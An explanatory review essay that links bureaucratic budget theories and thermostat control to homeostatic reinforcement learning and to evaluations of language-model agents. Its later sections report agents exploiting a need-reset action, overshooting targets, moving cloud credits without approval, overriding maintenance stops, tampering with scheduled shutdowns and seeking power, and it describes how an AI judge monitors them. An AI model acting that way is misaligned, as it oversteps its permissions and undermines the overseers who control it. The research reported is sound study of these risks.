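Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, objects that a large budget is worth little to an official who has to spend it all on the job. Friedman imagines one official who has $10 million but must buy $9.9 million worth of paper for tax forms, and another who has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be the second, so Friedman suggests that officials seek the largest surplus, which is the budget minus the lowest cost of the promised output. In Niskanen's example, the surplus is largest at 83 units of output. An official who wanted that surplus would produce half as much as Niskanen's official,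 with a budget about a third smaller, but would still take as much surplus as the sponsor allowed.

### Tests against spending and growth

McGuire (1981) published the first direct empirical tests of the model in *Public Choice*. The model predicts that demand for public services will look elastic, meaning that when the cost per unit falls, output rises by a larger percentage and total spending goes up. It also restricts how strongly the number of public employees can respond to their wages. Existing research on government activity supported neither prediction.

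This result counts against the model as a whole, which assumes both an ambitious official and a weak, poorly informed sponsor. If legislatures bargain better than Niskanen supposed, the predictions could fail even if every official wants a bigger budget.

Comparisons of public and private producers have not settled the matter either. Dollery and Hamburger describe a 1977 survey that found public producers less efficient in most of the activities it covered. But many of those producers sold their output by the unit, so they were not agencies in Niskanen's sense. A later review of the same studies concluded that competition mattered more than ownership.

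Growth is easier to observe than efficiency, and the model implies that each agency should grow steadily. Shaw notes in *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under* that studies have failed to confirm that departments gain staff and money over time, and that in many countries departments have shrunk. These findings are again weak evidence of what officials wanted, because their sponsors may have imposed the cuts.

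### Officials who prefer a smaller department

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy proposed a model in which senior officials may want their departments to shrink. It drops Niskanen's assumption that one person at the top decides what an agency does. Instead, many officials influence the decision, and a budget increase benefits them whether or not they worked for it. Senior officials do most of the work of securing an increase, but most of the benefit goes to the lower ranks, and senior officials have other ways to improve their own position.

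The model also defines several budgets for each agency. The core budget pays for the agency's own staff, offices and other running costs. The bureau budget adds what it pays to people and firms outside government, such as welfare benefits. The program budget adds what it passes on to other public bodies. For example, a welfare department might spend $200 million on its own operations, pay $5 billion in benefits and pass $300 million to local clinics. Its core budget would then be $200 million, its bureau budget $5.2 billion and its program budget $5.5 billion.

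A 10% rise in benefits would add $500 million to the program budget, which the government and the public watch most closely. It would add little to the core budget, which pays for salaries and perks. Senior officials in this department therefore have little reason to fight for the increase. Dunleavy expects more budget-maximizing in agencies that spend most of their money on their own operations, such as regulators, tax collectors and agencies that deliver services with their own staff.

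In Dunleavy's account, senior officials care mainly about the kind of work they do. They like innovative tasks, small units and closeness to the center of power, and they dislike routine management. An agency that advises ministers on policy therefore suits them better than one that pays benefits to hundreds of thousands of people. Dunleavy expects them to try to turn large delivery departments into small policy agencies by handing the delivery work to others, which he calls bureau-shaping.

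If the officials succeed, the total budget should fall and the core budget's share of it should rise. The welfare department might keep only a $20 million policy staff. Its program budget would then fall from $5.5 billion to that amount, and the core share would rise from under 4% to 100%. This would be an internal limit, because the officials would be giving up money their sponsor was willing to provide.

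### Two departments in New Zealand

Shaw tested bureau-shaping on a reorganization in New Zealand between 1997 and 1999, using annual reports and 22 interviews with ministers and senior officials. A new coalition government had agreed to merge the Department of Social Welfare's benefit payment service with the Department of Labour's employment service.

| | Social Welfare | Labour |
|---|---|---|
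| Senior officials' view of losing their service | In favor | Opposed |
| Change in staff | From 5,980 to fewer than 200 | Lost 1,294 of 2,196 |
| Core budget as a share of program budget | Rose from a small share to nearly all | Fell from a third to just under a quarter |

Social Welfare fits the model closely. Its senior managers had wanted for years to stop delivering services, and in 1992 they put each service into a separate unit, which later made them easy to detach. They also persuaded ministers to apply a new work requirement to everyone of working age on benefits, not just the long-term unemployed. This raised the number of people covered from about 83,000 to 354,000 and strengthened the case for a merger. A year after the benefits service left, the department gave up child protection too, and what remained became a small Ministry of Social Policy.

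Officials in the labour department fought to keep the employment service because they thought their policy advice would suffer without information from the people who ran it. They also warned that covering so many more people would cause difficulties. A budget maximizer would presumably have welcomed the larger program, and a bureau-shaper would have welcomed the merger, so these officials fit neither model. The department ended up smaller against their wishes, and it still bought many services from other organizations.

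Ministers had more influence than the model allows. Social Welfare officials conceded that they would probably not have got what they wanted without the coalition agreement. Both departments wanted the merged service to be an autonomous body outside the core public service, but the Cabinet made it a department. In April 2001, 18 months after the Ministry of Social Policy opened, a new government announced it would merge the ministry with the department that paid benefits. The Prime Minister consulted the head of the public service commission, but Shaw found no evidence that ministers asked other officials for advice.

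Even where Social Welfare officials did want a smaller department, the new department took over the benefits and their funding, so a large budget moved without being reduced. Shaw adds that officials may shed work for other reasons, such as efficiency, which would produce the same pattern in the accounts.

British evidence raises similar doubts. From 1988, the government moved much of its delivery work into separate "Next Steps" agencies, as officials would want under the bureau-shaping model. But Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, drew on interviews with 77 retired and serving senior civil servants from four departments and concluded that politicians played the major role in creating the agencies. The reforms left senior officials with more management to do. Some of the officials enjoyed management, and those at the very top did less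 policy work than people several grades below them.

Dunleavy relied on budget figures instead of interviews. Officials may misremember or misreport why they acted, but budget figures can't show whose idea a reform was. The New Zealand study is more convincing because it uses both kinds of evidence, and they agree in the case of Social Welfare.

### What senior officials say about spending

In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), the political scientist Julie Dolan used research from 1996 and 1997 to compare the spending preferences of the American public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career rank in the federal government. The magazine Government Executive reported that the executives favored more spending than the public on only two of 15 programs, the environment and foreign aid, and that fewer than 10% of them wanted to increase Social Security spending, compared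 with 47% of the public.

That gap is weak evidence about self-interest, because most senior executives work outside Social Security and would gain nothing from a larger budget for it. Their views on their own agencies' programs are more relevant. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, which their department handled, and thought public schools more deserving of an increase. Dolan argued that self-serving budget maximizers would have favored their own programs more clearly.

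Dolan also suggested that executives may know more than the public about current spending and what is politically possible. People who tell pollsters that government is wasteful often want more spent on particular programs, so comparing executives with the public can make the executives' spending preferences look modest.

What officials say about programs also differs from how they handle their own budgets. An official who thinks the country spends enough on AIDS research may still ask for ten more staff, because research grants come from the program budget and staff from the core budget. Survey answers also don't commit officials to anything. It would be more informative to compare what the same executives requested for their offices each year with what they received the year before, or to check whether they returned money they didn't need.

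### Agencies that turn down work

The political scientist James Q. Wilson collected cases of this conduct in *Bureaucracy* (1989), and the policy consultant davekasten recounts several in a review of the book. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did not want money for narcotics investigations, because agents could solve a kidnapping but never "solve" drug trafficking. The Department of Agriculture tried to give up the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The armed services accepted lower budgets in exchange for less oversight by the Pentagon.

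The officials had different reasons for these choices. According to the Kirkus review of Wilson's earlier book *The Investigators*, J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's longtime director, wanted to keep agents from temptation. Drug cases would have brought more money and staff, but also a risk of corruption that could damage the whole agency.

The kind of work an agency does can matter more than the amount, as it did at the Social Security Administration. Staff cheered when their offices began opening on nights and weekends to serve pensioners better. But when Congress later put them in charge of disability benefits too, they had to judge whether each applicant was really disabled. Morale collapsed and the agency missed its deadlines. Davekasten takes Wilson's main point to be that agencies want to keep doing what they already do, which usually isn't the best way to accumulate power.

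Wilson picked these cases because they were striking, so they can't show how often agencies refuse work. According to Law & Liberty's summary of his book, officials do care about budgets, jurisdiction and private benefits, but they don't simply maximize any of them. Agencies also have reasons not to give away too much of their work. According to Agri-Pulse's *History suggests moving USDA food programs unlikely*, longtime observers of the Department of Agriculture have speculated that it could hardly justify a place in the cabinet if it ran only farm programs.

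The FBI was selective again after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In *How Security Agencies Control Change*, Roberts (2009) found that the bureau was considering its long-term responsibilities when it resisted remaking itself as a counterterrorism agency to the degree that politicians asked. Its intelligence staff grew from 1,013 in the 2001 fiscal year to only 1,164 in early 2004. But the FBI wasn't reluctant to expand in general, because it took over some investigations of terrorist financing from the customs service, which were closer to the detective work its agents already did.

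### Whether autonomy is a form of power

An agency has autonomy when its officials can decide for themselves what to do and how to do it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Roberts quotes, treats autonomy as a form of bureaucratic power. Autonomy exists when elected politicians find it in their interest to defer to an agency's wishes, or to give the agency wide discretion for a long time.

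Autonomy often counts as power in the theorems' sense too, because it lets an official achieve more across many possible goals. Friedman's official with $1 million and no duties could do more things than the one with $10 million and a paper order to fill. When the armed services gave up money for less oversight, they may have exchanged one resource for another. Senior officials who give up a benefits service to spend more time advising ministers may likewise lose budget and gain influence.

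The FBI's refusal of drug work resembles the plumber's preference for a small firm more than a search for options. The FBI passed up more agents, informants and money, which would have been useful for many purposes, to protect its reputation and the work it already did well. This kind of autonomy helps an agency with its present mission but may leave it less able to pursue others.

It is unclear whether officials ever have enough autonomy. Complete freedom from oversight would be an upper limit, but an agency might have to keep winning allies to maintain it. None of these cases involves an agency that became secure in its independence, so they can't show whether its leaders would then stop seeking influence or use their freedom to expand.

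### Sponsors, laws and officials' own aims

A law can cut an agency's budget without changing its powers. In July 2025, Congress changed the formula that sets the budget of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency that regulates consumer lending. The change nearly halved the budget but did not alter the agency's powers or responsibilities (Zywicki, 2025). Separately, the administration tried to lay off up to 90% of the staff. Either the budget cut or the layoffs could shrink the agency even if every official in it wanted it to grow.

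A sponsor's limit depends on what the sponsor wants and can change with the next budget or government. A sponsor can also force an agency to grow. The FBI in Wilson's account took on drug enforcement, and Reason's *Getting Down to Details*, another review of *Bureaucracy*, calls it a reluctant participant in the drug war. The reluctance came from inside the agency, but officials could not refuse the work politicians assigned. New leaders who liked the work could also have ended the reluctance.

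Offering officials a larger budget is therefore a poor test of their aims if the money comes with new duties or closer supervision. Officials who refuse it might already have enough, or they might only dislike the conditions. The managers who kept their lawsuit windfalls faced no such conditions. A comparable test would offer an agency extra money for work its staff already like, with no added oversight. Niskanen's official would accept it every year, and Dunleavy's would accept it if it paid for more policy advice, at least while the unit stayed small. The Social Security staff who welcomed longer hours might well have accepted it too, so their dislike of disability cases doesn't show that they wanted a smaller agency.

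## Controllers and learning agents built around a set point

A thermostat turns off the heat because of a rule that an engineer chose. Simple controllers like this keep to their targets reliably, largely because they can do little else. Researchers have tried to build similar rules into agents that learn, with worse results. Some agents reset their own needs and neglected their task, and others kept consuming long after they had passed the target.

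### A heater with a target temperature

A feedback controller measures a quantity, subtracts it from the set point and acts on the difference, which engineers call the error. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, 97% of which used PID control. A PID controller's output is the sum of three terms. The proportional term depends on the present error, the integral term on the sum of all past errors, and the derivative term on the error predicted from its current trend. Most controllers leave out the derivative term, so they act only on present and past errors.

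Suppose a house loses 0.2 kW of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. When it is 0 °C outside, the house needs 4 kW to stay at its target of 20 °C. A controller with only a proportional term might supply 1 kW for each degree the house is below that target. The house then settles at 16.7 °C, where the 3.3-degree shortfall produces 3.3 kW of heat, equal to the heat loss. Tripling the response to 3 kW per degree brings the house to 18.75 °C, still short of the target. In many systems, a much stronger response would also make the temperature swing up and down.

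An integral term removes the remaining error. Suppose it adds 0.5 kW for each degree-hour (one degree of error for one hour). The term keeps growing while the house is below 20 °C, so the house can settle only at 20 °C. By then the term has accumulated 8 degree-hours and supplies the whole 4 kW. Åström and Murray prove that an integral term removes the error in any process that settles.

The heater also has a maximum output, say 6 kW. If the temperature outside drops to −15 °C, the house needs 7 kW, and the heater can keep it at only 15 °C. The error stays at 5 degrees, so the integral term adds another 2.5 kW to the demand every hour. After ten hours the demand exceeds 30 kW, and it keeps rising as long as the cold lasts.

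Engineers call this integral windup, and it makes the house overheat when the weather warms up. At 0 °C outside, full power would heat the house toward 30 °C, but the integral term starts to shrink only after the house has passed 20 °C. Even with the house at 30 °C, the term would take five hours to lose the 25 kW it gained in the cold.

The standard fix, which Calerga's *PID Windup* calls tracking, feeds the gap between the demanded and actual output back into the integral term. If the term shrinks each hour by the size of that gap, the demand in the example settles at 8.5 kW, where the correction cancels the hourly growth of 2.5 kW. A second method, described by the engineering society IEEE, stops the integral term entirely while the heater is at its limit. Neither method makes the house warmer, because the fix prevents the overshoot but can't remove the physical limit, as University of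 Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup* explains.

### What keeps a controller from acquiring

During windup, a controller's demand has no upper limit, even when its target is modest. This does little harm because the demand is only a number inside the controller. If someone connected the controller to an automatic purchasing system, it could order 30 kW of heaters on one cold night for a house that needed 7 kW.

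At least three things keep the controller from acquiring more resources. Overshooting counts as error, so 23 °C is as far from the 20 °C target as 17 °C is. The controller's only action is to set the heater somewhere between 0 and 6 kW. It has no model of the world that includes ways to get a bigger heater. Many controllers are also limited by a penalty on effort, which engineers add to save fuel or reduce wear.

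Some of these reasons would no longer apply if the controller could plan, because it would then have the model it now lacks. The two-sided error would remain, but it limits warmth, not the number of heaters. A planner that expected a night at −15 °C would have a good reason to get a second heater, and perhaps a third in case one broke.

A penalty on effort could even encourage the planner to buy more heaters, unless it also covered buying them. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squares of each heater's output in kW. One heater running at 4 kW would incur a penalty of 16, while two running at 2 kW each would produce the same heat with a total penalty of 8.

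The limited set of actions would be the most reliable constraint, since a planner that can only turn a dial can't order anything. But people respond to what the dial does. If a week at 15 °C would persuade the owner to install a larger heater, a planner that looks far enough ahead might let the house get cold to bring that about.

### Reward for returning to a set point

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Designers often choose a reward with no ceiling, such as points in a game. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a reward based on a set point, as a theory of how animals learn. An animal's "drive" is the distance between its internal state and the ideal state, and its reward is the amount by which an action reduces the drive:

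reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal's blood sugar is 6 units below its set point, and each meal raises it by 4. The first meal reduces the drive from 6 to 2, for a reward of 4. The second moves blood sugar from 2 below the set point to 2 above it, for a reward of 0. The third raises it to 6 above, for a reward of −4. In the version that Keramati and Gutkin prefer, drive grows faster than distance, so a meal also brings more reward to a hungrier animal. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) derives a similar penalty for overconsumption, and shows that relieving one need brings less reward when another is far from its set point.

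The total reward cannot exceed the starting drive because the intermediate drives cancel. If the drive goes from 6 to 2, back up to 5 and then to 0, the rewards are 4, −3 and 5, which add up to 6. Letting hunger return in order to eat again therefore adds nothing to the total.

Because of the same cancellation, every path from a drive of 6 to a drive of 0 earns a total reward of 6, even one that passes through a life-threatening 10. Discounting future rewards solves this problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to 0 still earns 6, but going by way of 10 earns −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that discounts the future gets the most reward by keeping its discounted deviations from the set point as small as possible. They suggest that this may be why animals discount future rewards.

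An agent with this reward can learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a warning cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they must have been warming themselves in advance. Simulated agents with the homeostatic reward learned to do the same.

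The theory also predicts that animals can learn deliberate precautions, such as pressing a lever for heat when a cue signals cold. An agent that can learn this could presumably also learn to stock up on fuel before winter. The drive depends only on the state of the body, so stored fuel, like a chipmunk's cache of acorns, has no set point and never counts as a surplus.

### Agents that could reset their own needs

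Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether capping a reward, which limits how much an agent can gain by cheating, protects it from exploitation. The experiments gave agents an easy way to cheat. In the first task, DoorKey, an agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It saw only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid. Solving the task earned between 0.1 and almost 1, depending on speed, and failure earned nothing.

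Metoyer added a homeostatic reward to help the agents learn. Each agent had three needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grew slightly at every step. The agent reduced these needs by seeing a new view, picking up an object, or opening or closing a door. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. The agent could satisfy the needs but not overfill them, so the goal was satiable but lacked a true set point, where error is possible in both directions.

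In some runs, an action that otherwise did nothing reset all three needs to zero. Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for 2 million steps per run. The runs covered two rates of need growth, with and without a standard procedure that rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience.

| Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved without reset action | Solved with reset action |
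|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, the agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, they had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door. They succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none of the 20 runs with it.

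The trained agents behaved more like random agents than like agents that had learned to press the reset button constantly. An agent choosing evenly among its seven actions would press reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 27% or 19% when needs grew fast. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in about one in six. Their average drive still stayed below 0.05, because an occasional press was enough to keep the needs low.

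### Why the reward was not to blame

The agents would have earned more by solving the task. The same cancellation as before limits what an agent can earn from the needs to 0.75 per episode, however often it presses reset. An agent that fails the task earns nothing else, so its total for the episode is at most 0.75.

A successful episode can earn about twice as much. The shortest solution to a typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps and earns about 0.98, or 0.83 after discounting. An agent that presses reset once and then follows this route earns almost 0.75 more. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task, at every growth rate used to train agents with the reset action, and always found a solution worth at least 1.46. The best solutions used the reset once or twice and then finished the task.

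Metoyer did this calculation after the experiments. It also assumes an agent that knows the whole layout, so it doesn't show the best strategy for an agent that sees only a small patch. In the runs without a reset action, the margin was smaller when needs grew fastest, at 1/20 per step. On 35 of the 200 DoorKey layouts, the shortest route then failed to beat the cap, and the agent had to drop the key and pick it up again once to do better.

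Metoyer suggests that the agents failed because acting almost at random already earned them most of the cap. Each press gave an immediate reward, while the agents rarely reached the goal, so the frequent small rewards may have obscured the occasional large one. The logs are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal by chance, typically within the first 30,000 steps, but few of those that later failed had ever learned to reach it regularly.

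A small penalty for pressing reset solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs solved DoorKey, and with 0.1 all 20 did. In a simplified version of the task, the best strategy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds 0.0114 per press. A small penalty per unit had the same effect on the nearly satisfied agents discussed earlier.

The cap may still have prevented another kind of exploitation. Some agents without the reset action kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve one need, even though their other needs stayed high and they lost reward overall. With the rescaling procedure on, 18 of 20 agents did this when needs grew by 1/30 per step, but none did at 1/160. With it off, none did at either rate tested. When the same kinds of events earned an uncapped bonus, also with rescaling off, all 20 agents repeated them, with about 297 pick-ups per episode.

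Metoyer wrote down predictions before most of the experiments and reports that 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. A formula for how tempting repeated pick-ups would be did not predict which agents made them. Starting agents near the goal did not stop the repeated pick-ups, and the habit did not persist in KeyCorridor. Agents learned no faster with needs that refilled than with needs they could relieve only once. Metoyer also expected the penalty of 0.1 to be too low and predicted that 3 of 20 runs would solve the task, but more did.

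Metoyer tested one learning algorithm, with nearly the same settings throughout, on two small tasks. Metoyer did not vary how much the algorithm encourages random behavior, which could matter a great deal. The experiments do show that limiting what an agent seeks can keep it from doing its task as well as from accumulating resources. None of these agents accumulated anything, but most of those with a reset action also failed at their task.

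### Tests with food, water and gold

In Metoyer's tasks, the agents' needs helped them learn something else. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024; early versions co-authored with Joel Pyykkö) made staying near a set point the task itself. Its eight main benchmarks use a 5 × 5 grid with food and sometimes water, predators or coins. In the homeostasis benchmark, an agent loses points if it has eaten too little or too much.

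Pihlakas compared three learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), the language model GPT-4o-mini, an agent that moved at random, and one that followed handwritten rules. The table shows average scores on layouts that varied between episodes. The scores for DQN and PPO are from the best of three network designs.

| Benchmark | Random | DQN | PPO | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
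| Food, no limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 9.5 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food with a set point | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.3 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and drink with set points | −181.8 | −182.1 | −184.5 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Food that regrows | 9.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini collected unlimited food about as well as the handwritten rules, but they did no better than chance when the task had a set point. Simple rules scored well on that task, so it was possible. DQN improved to −73 at best when the layout never changed. The averages don't distinguish starvation from overeating, and GPT-4o-mini had only one trial per benchmark, so the scores are better evidence that the agents failed than of how.

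When food regrew, the random agent beat all the others. It found food slowly, so the food had time to spread across the map. Someone who looked only at how much food was left might have thought the random agent was showing restraint. The handwritten rules did worst because they included no rule about letting food regrow.

### Language models with one target and with two

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map, so a language model only had to pick numbers. In the simplest test, the model had to keep one quantity near a target for 100 steps while random changes pushed it up or down. At each step, the model saw the full history of its choices and rewards and chose how much to add. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, each played ten rounds and mostly succeeded, adding nothing when the level was already too high.

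With two independent quantities, both models sometimes pushed one far beyond its target. In one round, GPT-4o mini first behaved sensibly, then added 5, 10, 15, 20 and so on to the second quantity, with occasional pauses. By step 99 the model was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target of 100. The model got one point per unit consumed and lost ten per unit of excess, so that step earned 325 points and lost about 110,000.

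In another test, the models divided ten units per step between two totals, each with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku split them nearly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put everything into one total and finished with 1,076 and 154. An even split would have earned about a third more, before counting the penalty for imbalance. A hint about balance in the instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

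The forum post *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* proposes balancing several targets by minimizing the sum of their squared deviations. Missing one target by 10 then counts as 100, while missing two by 5 each counts as 50, so neglecting one need is worse than falling slightly short on both. The *BioBlue* models saw the reward for each quantity separately, so they did not have to work out such a rule, but they still ignored the growing losses.

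Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures resemble runaway optimization, but they also suggest that the models may have been continuing patterns in their own past answers. The second explanation seems to fit the logs better. In one round, GPT-4o mini had overshot the second target by more than 200 when it added 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 in successive steps. An agent maximizing that quantity would not have steadily reduced its additions, and one aiming for the target would have added nothing. The published logs are selected examples without overall failure rates, and today's models are far more capable, so the results don't show how common such failures are now.

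Metoyer's result with a small price has a rough parallel in a test of language models that share a resource. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) gave agents built on GPT-4.1 Mini a limited need and let them request as much as they liked. When told to maximize everyone's welfare, the agents had an average overclaim ratio of 0.64 without a cap and 0.04 with a congestion price, a charge that depends on crowding. A visible cap combined with an instruction to ask only for what they needed reduced the ratio to zero. With the cap alone, some agents aimed for it. Among agents that needed less than 30 units, 16 of 256 requested exactly the cap when they could see it, compared with 2 of 256 when it was hidden.

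Language models also stop working when nobody has told them to. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents improved programs that played games such as StarCraft II. Most sessions with one of the games, which involved exploring a dungeon, never reached the top score. Session length depended mostly on the model and hardly at all on the game, although agents did stop sooner once the score had reached its ceiling. Before stopping, most models tested their program again without changing it. The exception was a model called Astra, which always fixed its program after a failed test before stopping. The other models seem to have stopped because of an internal limit on effort that was only loosely connected to whether they had met the goal.

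## Tests of resource acquisition by language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can run commands, spend money and log in to other people's accounts, so it has far more ways to acquire resources than a thermostat does. In tests published since late 2025, agents seldom took things without permission when the permitted way of finishing their task worked, but they took them much more often when it failed. The extra money or access nearly always helped with the task, which suggests that the agents took it to finish the task rather than to stockpile resources. But most of the tests recorded only whether an agent exceeded its permissions, so they provide little evidence of how much an agent would take if nothing were forbidden.

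### Overreach and accumulation

Suppose an agent needs 100 hours of computing time for a job, and its team has 60. If the agent takes 40 hours from another team without asking, it breaks a rule but takes only what the job needs. If it takes 400, the job can't use 360 of them, and if it keeps taking hours after the job has finished, it is accumulating. An agent can also accumulate without breaking any rule, by claiming 400 hours because nobody told it not to. Access is also a resource, since an administrator's password is useful for many goals.

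METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which defines overreach as how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. This definition concerns permission rather than the amount an agent accumulates. Overreach and accumulation often occur together, but a test that counts broken rules can miss an agent that hoards everything it is allowed to have.

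### Seven models in charge of a server

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) classify an agent as power-seeking if it acquires resources, evades oversight or resists shutdown beyond what its task requires. They gave seven models control of a Linux computer in a closed test environment and assigned them routine maintenance. One task was to create a user named "auditor" whose only permission was to read the log files. A power-seeking agent might also give itself permanent administrator rights.

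Each run had ten tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The researchers varied two things in the instructions: a warning that they would terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of the automatic tests, and a notice that they would review its work for shortcuts. Ten runs of each of the four combinations gave 400 tasks per model, or 2,800 in all.

An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 51 tasks (1.8%) as power-seeking. Human reviewers checked all 51 and overturned 11, which meant the judge had wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the tasks without power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues corrected each model's rate for these errors, so a raw rate of 6% became (6 − 0.4)/0.996, or about 5.6%.

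The table also gives each model's average score for resource acquisition, which covers hoarding, needless data collection and network scanning. The judge scored this from 0 to 1, and the averages appear here as uncorrected percentages.

| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Resource acquisition, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.8% |
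| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 3.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.0% |

The seven models had an average resource score of 0.87%. The model with the highest rate of power-seeking acquired hardly anything. GPT-5 mini had the highest resource score but nearly the lowest rate of power-seeking, presumably because most of what it acquired was too minor for the judge to count. None of the transcripts in Azarm and colleagues' paper shows an agent hoarding anything.

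Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is partly due to confusion about its tasks. The model had access to the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one it sometimes started another without being told to, inferring the task from its name. Azarm and colleagues regard this as hallucination and acknowledge that a separate category for it would have lowered the rate. In one run, the model installed two programs for a task it had made up. The judge scored this as changing the environment, though it could also have counted as acquiring resources.

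The label "self-preservation" is also open to dispute. After receiving the termination warning, Claude Opus 4.6 often returned to tasks it had failed, with the openly stated aim of raising its pass rate above 70%, which is behavior most employers would welcome from an employee on notice.

To check that the judge could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and continue despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, but their average resource score was only 7.4%, so a low average on this scale does not rule out clear cases. The control shows only that the judge detects blatant power-seeking, and subtle cases are harder to detect. Human reviewers agreed with every "innocent" verdict they sampled, and Azarm and colleagues assumed that they would have agreed with all 2,749.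 If 1% of these verdicts were missed cases, the total would rise from 40 to about 67.

Agents sought power more often when they struggled, doing so in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer, though Gemini's hallucinations may explain part of the difference. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of its tasks. Its clean record may therefore be due as much to a lack of persistence as to restraint.

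### When the permitted route fails

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested what agents do when they can't finish a task in the permitted way. It used seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Three shortcuts involve taking or moving resources. An agent can cover a shortage of cloud credits by moving credits from another team without the finance department's approval, submit a job through an account with higher limits than its own, or transfer tokens into a restricted reserve so that a report passes an audit. The other shortcuts include overriding a maintenance stop and tampering with a scheduled shutdown.

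Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 trials. The models took the shortcut in 86 trials (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Of the 86 cases, 73 occurred in three tasks: those with the cloud credits, the maintenance stop and the computer due for shutdown. The other 13 occurred in the remaining four tasks, which included those with the borrowed account and the token reserve. Of the three resource tasks, only the one with the cloud credits often led models to take the shortcut.

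Each condition covered 210 trials. The rates below follow from the baseline and the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Condition | Trials in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open (baseline) | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
| Success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Success critical, with existential stakes | 1.4% |
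| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route closed | 17.6% |

Closing the official route increased the agents' use of the shortcut from 4 trials to 37, a rise of 15.7 percentage points. Even with that route closed, the agents avoided the shortcut in more than four-fifths of the trials, although this usually meant failing the task.

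The condition in which the shortcut was permitted but useless is the most informative about accumulation. An agent that valued money or access for its own sake would have taken the shortcut, since it had permission and nothing to lose. Agents took it in only about one trial in 210, compared with 17 when it helped with the task. The comparison pools all seven tasks, so it is not a pure measure of interest in resources, but it suggests that the agents took the shortcut as a means of completing the task.

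The amounts taken support the same conclusion. In one trial with the official route closed, the team was still 500 credits short after the agent had tried the permitted steps. GLM-5.1 moved exactly 500 credits from the other team and noted that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5, facing the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 broke the rule but, like the agent that takes 40 hours of computing time, took no more than it needed.

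Three AI models later reviewed the records of all 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent had used a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first, and in 78 it connected the shortcut to the task in its own text. The other three cases look like scoring errors. In two of them, the scoring program apparently mistook a command that reads a file for one that writes to it.

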